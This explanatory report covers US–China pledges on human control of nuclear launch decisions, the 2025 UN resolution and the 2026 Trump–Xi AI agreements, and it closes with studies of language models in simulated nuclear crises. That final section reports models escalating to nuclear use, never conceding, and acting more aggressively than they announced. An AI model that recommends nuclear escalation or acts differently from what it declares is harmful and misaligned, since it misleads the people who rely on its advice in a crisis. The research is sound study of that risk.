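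China had seemed unwilling to make such an agreement. GZERO Media says it had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months, and the Lowy Institute refers to earlier reports that the Americans were pushing a reluctant Beijing towards it. At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter said that China had refused that autumn to sign a document from a Seoul summit that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan replied that Washington "did not have this agreement at Woodside", the Californian estate where Biden and Xi had met a year earlier, and that it had the agreement now. He let the reporters draw their own conclusions and told them to ask the Chinese government about its reasons.

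US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, between the two summits, and accounts differ on whether those talks contributed to the agreement. Dawn's news report *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) states that the talks "are not believed to have touched on" decisions about nuclear weapons. However, the White House introduced the results of the Lima meeting with the phrase "Building on a candid and constructive dialogue on AI", which could suggest that the Geneva talks helped lead to the agreement.

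The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The White House attached its phrase to the sentence about AI risk and safety, not to the separate nuclear sentence that follows. Governments also tend to present each meeting as a result of the last. The Chinese text lists the dialogue and the nuclear principle in one sentence, with no claim that one led to the other.

Dawn's statement also has a weakness, since "not believed" is hedged and has no named source. Still, the confusion over the agenda that Ryan Hass described makes it unlikely that the two governments settled a nuclear principle in Geneva. The talks there may have made a later agreement on AI easier without addressing the nuclear principle. Separate official talks on nuclear arms are also an unlikely origin, because they resumed only briefly in November 2023 and then stalled.

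Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have claimed some of the credit for the statement. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Andrew Forrest, the dialogue's funder, said the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". Colin Kahl said only that the presidents had endorsed the group's principle.

The dates do not support Forrest's claim. The teams published their glossaries in August 2024, and if the reporter at Sullivan's briefing was right about Seoul, China still refused to sign a similar principle after that. The American policy is also older than the glossaries, and Kahl was a senior Pentagon official in 2022, when the United States, Britain and France issued their joint pledge. The idea could therefore have passed from the American government into the dialogue as easily as the other way.

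Although American officials did not need experts to invent the principle, the dialogue may have helped by showing them that well-connected Chinese experts could accept it. Kahl's account is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

### What the sentence covers

The Lima sentence rules out a machine that decides by itself to launch nuclear weapons, but it settles very little else. Because it does not mention AI, it applies as much to a simple computer wired to seismic sensors as to an advanced model.

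The statement does not cover the warnings and advice that reach a president before a decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could automate those further without breaking it. It also does not cover steps that prepare for nuclear war but do not amount to using a weapon, such as raising the alert level or moving warheads to their launchers. GZERO Media's paraphrase, that people would make any decision to "deploy" nuclear weapons, would include such steps if "deploy" had its military sense, but the presidents spoke only of using the weapons.

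Conventional weapons fall under the statement's separate sentence on military AI, in which the two leaders urged prudence but did not prohibit anything. That sentence would not prevent an autonomous drone from starting a crisis in which leaders had to consider using nuclear weapons.

The statement does not define its terms. "Human control" could mean that one person approves a launch, that several do, or that somebody could stop a launch already in progress. The presidents also did not include the word "meaningful", which the American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had defined three months earlier, or any provision for verification.

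Other writers have often described the sentence as broader than it is. According to FMT's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, neither nation would "turn over control of nuclear weapons" to AI programs, and "control" could include the systems that guard, track or aim them. Bucknall and colleagues went further, describing the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. The White House readout does not mention those systems, and many existing command systems would break such a promise. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) is closer to the text, saying that people, not AI, would control "any decision to use nuclear weapons".

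The two governments have agreed about only one step in nuclear command, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Someone who believes they have already kept AI out of nuclear command altogether will wrongly drop the subject from a list of areas for cooperation.

### A false alarm, worked through

An example with invented figures shows how much can depend on the steps before the decision. Suppose that a warning system reports either "attack" or "no attack" once in each fixed period. The chance that an attack is under way in a given period is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without an attack.

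A president who knows that the system catches 99% of attacks might assume that an alarm is almost certainly genuine. Over 10 million periods, the expected numbers are:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,998,900 | 9,998,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms are real, which is about 9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

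(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

The system rarely misses an attack or raises a false alarm. But periods without an attack outnumber periods with one by almost 100,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are attacks.

A president who ordered a launch whenever the alarm sounded would comply with the Lima sentence, because a person would make the decision every time. In about ten cases out of eleven, this president would start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm. An automatic launcher connected to the same alarm would do the same. The president would be in control only in name, because the decision would add no information or judgment to the alarm.

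A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even if the system caught every attack, an alarm would be real only about 9% of the time. Cutting false alarms from one in 10,000 periods to one in a million would raise that figure to about 91%. This is a serious argument for using AI in early warning, provided that it can recognise the sunlight, debris and software faults that have misled older systems. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, also thinks that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in nuclear decisions, but warns that its limitations could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

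Unlike the president in the example, a real president would not know the system's true error rates. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an RSIS commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, notes that developers have little data to train or test AI for nuclear command, and that a system that does well in simulations may perform poorly in real operations. No country has a record of real nuclear missile attacks from which to calculate a detection rate.

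Suppose a second, independent sensor also reports an attack, and that it has the same error rates but relies on different physics. The probability that the attack is real rises from 9% to about 99.9%, because two unrelated faults are very unlikely to coincide. American practice therefore calls for both satellites and radars. But if one error in a shared AI model produces both reports, the probability stays at 9%.

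How far a leader should trust an alarm also depends on the circumstances. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack in a given period might be 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm from the original system would then be real about 91% of the time. A leader should therefore doubt an alarm in a quiet month even if the same alarm would deserve belief during a war. People can supply this context, which is one of the best reasons to keep them involved. But they need an estimate of how tense the situation is, and analysts may get that from software too, so even a president who carefully weighs an alarm against the background could be relying on machines for both.

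Mennesson and Harjani argue that operators under pressure may rely too much on a model's recommendations because these can look more objective than a colleague's. A president with less than ten minutes to decide could hardly check how the software had reached its conclusion. To protect human judgment, a pledge would need to address how reliable the warnings are, how independent their sources are and how long leaders have to consider them.

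### Whether the pledge cost anything

The easiest criticism of the Lima sentence is that it did not require either country to dismantle a system, cancel a programme or disclose anything. The United States already had a stricter policy, and Sullivan told reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. Such a promise could even do some harm if the public concluded that the two countries had dealt with AI in nuclear command.

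According to the White House transcript, Sullivan answered that "you need to start somewhere". He saw a longer-term danger in two nuclear powers, both strong in AI, being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He also stressed that the two countries had never made such a statement before. NHPR reported that it was the first time China had made it at all.

China's agreement gives the reply its force. If the reports of resistance are accurate, Beijing withheld its agreement to the principle for months before granting it, which suggests that the sentence was something of a diplomatic concession, though not a military one. A promise can also be easier to get before anyone wants to break it. As missiles get faster and software improves, a government may one day want to automate more of its response, and its officials would then have to explain why they were abandoning a position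 their president had affirmed.

That restraint depends on someone noticing a violation, and the agreement provides no way to detect one. The agreement would therefore do little to restrain a government that wanted to cheat. It could help more between governments that don't want to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons but fear that the other might, since each now has at least the other's public statement as a reason to doubt its worst suspicions.

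The critics are therefore right about the immediate military effect, and the sentence's value depends on what it leads to. Sullivan called the agreement a foundation for reducing nuclear risk, meaning practices that prevent mistakes and miscalculation, as distinct from arms control, which limits the number and placement of weapons. But he said he was not predicting further steps and had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward. The Lowy Institute took his remarks to mean that military officials still had significant work to do to give the principle substance.

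### The General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command

UN officials tried to extend the principle to other states. In a June 2025 report, Secretary-General António Guterres urged every state with nuclear weapons to agree that people, not machines, would make any decision to use them, as Bruun and colleagues record. In September he told the Security Council that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", as quoted in Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

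On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the Lima principle in its preamble and places it "in the context of" military AI, a link that the White House's sentence on nuclear weapons did not state. It also quotes the British and French pledge and urges other states to make similar declarations.

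The Assembly then went well beyond the Lima statement by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This demand also covers warnings and advice, which the presidents had left out. The preamble's reasons include less time to respond, hallucinations (confident but false outputs) and the danger that someone might exploit or break into a system.

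A further paragraph asks nuclear-armed states that have not yet done so to publish policies stating that their command systems should remain under human control and should "not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The states should explain how they put this into practice and, as far as national security allows, report on it voluntarily. The Assembly also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for 2026. Like other resolutions of its kind, this one is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". The Assembly did not define human control, and Mennesson and Harjani identify defining it as one of the main remaining tasks.

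The United Nations records 118 votes in favour of the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No state with nuclear weapons voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The reasons differed, according to Mennesson and Harjani's summary for RSIS. Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. China, which only abstained, gave similar reasons. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states run and disclose their systems.

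The Western objection has some basis in the text. The Assembly mentioned opportunities for AI only in verifying and supporting disarmament, not in making warnings more accurate. That omission matters because, as the false-alarm example shows, a large enough reduction in false alarms would make an alarm far more trustworthy. But the resolution would not prohibit an AI system that reduced false alarms. It would require people to control and oversee the system, which the three governments say they already do.

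Some accounts of the vote also cite a reason that the United States gave for its vote on a different resolution, the wider one on military AI. In that *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation told the committee that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The statement did not mention nuclear command. Klare reasonably describes the two votes as consistent with the same outlook. The United States had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, before the change of administration.

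Britain and France opposed a text that quoted their own pledge approvingly, and the United States opposed a demand that its stated policy already comes close to meeting. The nuclear powers evidently distinguish between adopting a rule themselves and letting the General Assembly set one, so the vote is not evidence that they want machines to launch their weapons. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about how they should behave.

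China's abstention is harder to interpret. It did not contradict the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Beijing passed up a chance to support human control over the rest of the nuclear command system. A year later, the Lima agreement had therefore not become the basis for a broader joint position. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) likewise calls the resolution a cautious move that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit.

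### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military AI more generally. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in 2023, and the first summit set up an independent commission to write guidance for governments. China declined to sign the document from the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, two months before the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima. The organisers postponed the third from September 2025 to February 2026, according to Bruun and colleagues.

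Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries declined to join the declaration of the meeting held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation and presented the country's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Li also asked all countries to be prudent, which recalls the Lima sentence on military AI but adds no rule to it.

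The United States' objection to UN control over AI cannot explain its refusal, because the summits take place outside the UN. Three months earlier, the American delegation in New York had said that it would welcome engagement with other nations on military AI outside the UN. China's refusal fits an older pattern. Beijing had declined to sign a multilateral text in Seoul and then affirmed the nuclear principle with Washington alone. This is one reason why people who wanted to extend the principle in 2026 looked to the talks between Trump and Xi.

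## The Trump–Xi agreements of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In May they agreed to open a government dialogue on it, and in September they added a channel for reporting incidents. After the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's published account of that meeting does not include this point.

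| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Talks on "AI protocols", to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments on AI, with no stated agenda |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents"; AI must stay under human control |
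| Shenzhen, 19 November | A human must be involved in major military actions | AI must always remain under human control |

### Beijing: a dialogue without an agenda

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, announced the first agreement four days after Trump left Beijing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said only that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue on it. He named no topics, dates or participants.

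According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent called the talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have stressed the danger of such proliferation since 2023. The aim of halting it involves no limits on either country's armed forces. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader agenda, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

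Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they did not. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the governments planned to meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and discuss the risks of frontier models.

### What Chinese experts wanted on the agenda

Several Chinese specialists published ideas for the agenda around the time of the Beijing summit. They did not speak for their government, but they had an unusual opportunity to shape the agenda because neither government had published a detailed one.

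Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, wanted to build on the 2024 nuclear principle in two ways. A "horizontal" extension would take it to other nuclear powers and the UN, and a "vertical" one would turn it into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks, including red lines that both countries could accept.

Britain and France had already made a stronger pledge in 2022, so agreeing would add little to their commitments, although Russia's agreement might be harder to get. The vertical direction is more ambitious because detailed procedures would require the United States and China to discuss how their own command systems use AI before a leader makes a decision. Sun also suggested several non-military topics, including loss of control over AI agents, misuse by terrorists, deepfakes, employment and the use of AI against climate change.

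Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred "narrow, issue-specific areas". She proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises based on hypothetical accidents, talks about terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. The technical exchanges would fit easily into the Singapore Consensus, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had already tried the exercises and the talks about terminology. Like security specialists, she favored communication about incidents because she worried that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

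Even narrow cooperation can be risky. Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as riskier than written protocols, so a common format for incident reports would be an easier place to start than Xiao's technical exchanges.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, offered the most mixed list, covering cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure, red lines in nuclear command, and crisis communication. Cai also set three conditions. The first was that China would exchange testing methods and incident reports but would not accept review procedures that the United States had defined alone. The second was that security should not become a pretext for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers. The third was that poorer countries should have a say, so that AI governance is not limited to a few powers.

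The table shows which topics each expert proposed, going by the newsletter's summaries.

| Topic | Sun | Xiao | Cai | Where it is more usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Yes | No | Yes | Security lists |
| Communication about incidents or crises | No | Yes | Yes | Security lists |
| Methods for evaluating models | No | Yes | Yes | Scientist consensus documents |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | Scientist consensus documents |

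None of the three experts mentioned autonomous weapons, unless Cai's "autonomous systems" include them. Otherwise they took topics from both traditions, and none treated nuclear command and the safety of general-purpose AI as competing subjects.

An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, connects the two. It cites the International AI Safety Report on how quickly general-purpose AI is advancing and warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. If that is right, a government that cares only about nuclear stability still has a reason to discuss loss of control, the scientists' main concern.

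### Washington: two names for one dialogue

Economic officials prepared the September agreements. According to Lonergan, Bessent's team met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents the AI talks as part of consultations on trade. Trade negotiators can discuss military AI, but they do not control the weapons, so any detailed commitment would have to involve the defence ministries.

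Beijing did not at first publicly confirm what Bessent described. On 24 September, a New York Times reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China had agreed to an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). The ministry settled the question two days later in its own list of outcomes.

On AI, that list (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026) matches the American fact sheet (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026) almost word for word. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. Lonergan's comparison, which used the Chinese account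 of the leaders' conversation, made the two governments look further apart than they were.

The two governments differed on what to call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Asked about this, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording but did not say that China would use it, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The two texts probably cover the same incidents, since the White House seems to mean AI in general. The difference could matter if anyone took the American term literally, because elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people, and a channel for incidents with such systems would exclude a faulty drone.

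The sentence about human control has a weaker status than the dialogue and the channel because it comes from the Chinese account of the talks and is not one of the eight agreed points. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi had said much the same in public, while Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The evidence supports treating human control over AI as a Chinese position in September, not as a joint commitment.

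Military matters appear separately, after the eight points. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", with no mention of AI. Neither government has explained which line its officials should use for an event that is both an AI incident and a military crisis, such as one navy's autonomous vessel ramming the other's ship. Officials on the two lines could give different explanations, or each office could assume that the other had called.

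The threshold for using the AI channel is also unknown. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### How to judge the dialogue and the channel

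The dialogue and the channel achieve nothing as arms control, since they would not change which country is ahead in AI, so Lonergan judges them as confidence-building measures. Bessent described their purpose similarly when he called for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

Lonergan's approach assumes that both governments fear misunderstanding enough to talk. She finds some support in a 2021 Chinese position paper, which warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. She also thinks both countries worry about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Yet both expect AI to improve their intelligence, targeting and command, which makes them reluctant to give it up. A channel suits them because they can explain an accident to each other without giving up any weapon.

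ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes a similar assessment from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University. Both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but Kreps thinks it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because both also value AI as a way to compete. This is a good reason to try modest measures first, but also a reason not to expect them to lead to stricter ones.

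Lonergan's account implies several limits to these measures. They can help with an accident but not with a deliberate attack, since a government that intends to escalate has no misunderstanding to correct. They are voluntary, so either country can abandon them during a crisis, when they would be most useful. There is also no verification, so a government that receives an explanation has to decide for itself whether to believe it. Officials may find a real explanation easier to believe if the two countries have discussed hypothetical accidents for years.

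The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want to report an American chatbot that spread political material banned in China, which American officials would be unlikely to consider a security incident. Agreeing on a few examples of incidents in advance, naming the offices at each end, and holding a test call would each help the channel more than another statement of principle.

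### Shenzhen: an agreement that one side announced

Bessent's plans for the third meeting were mostly about advanced models. In a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Testing before release is a typical topic on the scientists' lists. The phrase about human judgment concerned advanced AI in general, though out of context it could refer to weapons.

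The meeting took place on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the presidents' public positions were still far apart that day. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not its definition.

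The agreement on military AI became public the next day, when Bessent gave an interview to CNBC after returning to the United States. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's main achievements and said it was unrelated to the competition over AI, in which the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips that same week.

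The Chinese account does not mention such an agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was close to what he had said in September, and he did not mention armed forces. The only agreement expressly described in the Chinese text is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. By early December, Beijing did not appear to have confirmed Bessent's version.

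That silence does not prove Bessent wrong. Xi may have agreed in conversation without wanting to commit the Chinese military in writing, or he may have spoken generally about human control and Bessent took this to include military decisions. Both explanations fit the published record. But Beijing had confirmed such points quickly before. In 2024 a foreign ministry spokesperson added the missing sentence on military AI within four hours, and in September 2026 the ministry confirmed the incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal. The longer silence this time is a reason for caution about calling the Shenzhen point a joint commitment.

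It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place in November, as both governments had promised. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the talks were still due, and there seems to be no public report of a separate session since. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported before the summit that the Americans planned to discuss superintelligence with Chinese officials in Shenzhen. The governments met their deadline if that discussion counts as the promised dialogue, but there is no sign that they did if the dialogue requires officials to work through an agenda of their own.

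On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military agreement would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where China could confirm the point or drop it.

### Whether Shenzhen widens the nuclear principle

If Bessent's account is accurate, the two presidents have extended the 2024 principle of human control from nuclear weapons to military force in general. They have also weakened it, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

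| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, by Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Nuclear | All |
| Decisions covered | Any decision to use them | "Major" actions, or in one version "any military decisions" |
| Role of people | "Control" | Being "involved" |
| Public source | Readouts from both governments | An interview with the US treasury secretary |

The new agreement adds nothing on nuclear weapons. It would cover a launch, which is a major military action, but the older principle already requires more than just human involvement. Any change would therefore concern conventional weapons, for which the presidents had only recommended prudence in 2024.

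How much would change depends on which of Bessent's phrases is taken as the rule. In the same interview in which he spoke of "any military decisions", he also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered a large group of drones into battle and then let them choose their own targets for a week would comply with the third phrase, because a person launched the operation. The first would forbid this, because nobody is involved when a drone selects a target. The second could be read either way.

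These were spoken remarks, and Bessent may not have meant them to differ. Negotiators writing the rule down would still have to choose one version, and the narrowest would be the easiest for both militaries to accept. It would barely restrict autonomous weapons, since commanders normally decide when an operation begins.

The word "major" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to an operation's size or its consequences. A definition based on size would exclude an autonomous aircraft shooting down a single patrol plane, even though that might start a war. One based on consequences would require commanders to know them in advance. An AI system might disable a rival's early-warning satellite without using explosives or killing anyone, yet the rival could interpret this as the start of a nuclear attack.

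Some threshold makes sense because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to fire back, too little time for anyone to approve each shot. Neither navy would accept a rule that stopped its defences from working. Colin Kahl's proposed rule for peacetime encounters needs no threshold because it covers every use of a weapon, so it would apply to the patrol plane, which a rule about "major" actions might miss.

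"Involved" is even less specific. It could mean that a person approves each strike, watches and can intervene, or approved the plan the day before. It could also describe the president in the false-alarm example, who launches whenever the warning system reports an attack. The Brookings glossary's definition of "meaningful human control" would exclude the weakest of these readings, but Bessent mentioned no comparable requirement.

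The agreement may not require the United States to change anything, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is already at least as strict. The main gain would be a public Chinese commitment, as with the nuclear principle in 2024, but Beijing does not appear to have made one this time.

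## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A rule that people must be involved in military decisions, like the one Bessent described after Shenzhen, does not stop those people from taking bad advice from software. Researchers concerned about such advice have placed large language models, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots, in simulated crises to see what they recommend. The researchers, who work at universities, think tanks and companies, do not propose that the models should make nuclear decisions. They use mostly commercial models and publish their methods, so AI scientists can evidently study at least part of military AI with civilian tools.

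### Two studies from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models act for invented nations. All five escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move game about a US–China crisis. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a team's actions directly or first had the model simulate a discussion among the players.

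Jacquelyn Schneider, a security specialist who ran war games for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, co-authored both studies. She has therefore worked on this question with AI researchers and with Chinese counterparts.

### Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

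In every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Neither received the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action, but the models were given only verbal descriptions. The scores included 125 for nuclear signalling such as alerts, 450 for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening strategic strikes and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game.

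| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear signalling, a much milder step. The paper contains both figures, since both sides also signalled in 95% of the games.

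No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In games without a deadline, it lost to both rivals every time and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of cases. In games with one, it always used them and won 75% of the time. A test without a deadline would therefore have made the model look safe. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. Outsiders cannot check this without OpenAI's training data. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the change.

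These models played more strategically than those of 2024. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels 60–70% of its actions went further than its announcements. Part of the change may come from the game, in which models made announcements and chose actions separately and played long enough for reputation to matter.

### The accident rule

Gemini deliberately chose one of the three all-out wars in Payne's games. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a random rule raised it to the maximum. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe.

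A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis. The accidents happened 46 times in 21 games, and the published totals count them together with deliberate choices. Payne wanted the rule to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure, and to test whether models could tell an accident from an attack. The rule could not test this in GPT-5.2's two cases, because the war ended the game at once.

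The objection is correct about what the totals measure. Payne acknowledges in the main text that the rule caused both wars, but still describes them as GPT-5.2's choice in some footnotes. The 14% in the table therefore includes no deliberate decision to start an all-out war.

### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

A much larger test came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models. Half concern escalation in a crisis, and the others arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the threat that country faced. Each model answered every prompt five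 times.

In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening force, or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

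The models' answers depended more on which country they advised than on the added sentences. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

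Doctrine is a less convincing explanation for the results of an informal test of a newer model. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked AI models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude chose to strike China in 10 of 12 runs when advising the United States, but never chose to strike the United States when advising China in the same situation. This is weak evidence because the test is small and a related pattern in Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not appear in Opus 5.5. If the effect is real, though, Washington and Beijing could get different advice from the same model in the same crisis.

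### How far wording changes the advice

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied the language of a simulation in which nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were the same in every run, so each model made only one decision, in the tenth round. Each model's score was the share of 30 runs in which it launched a nuclear strike.

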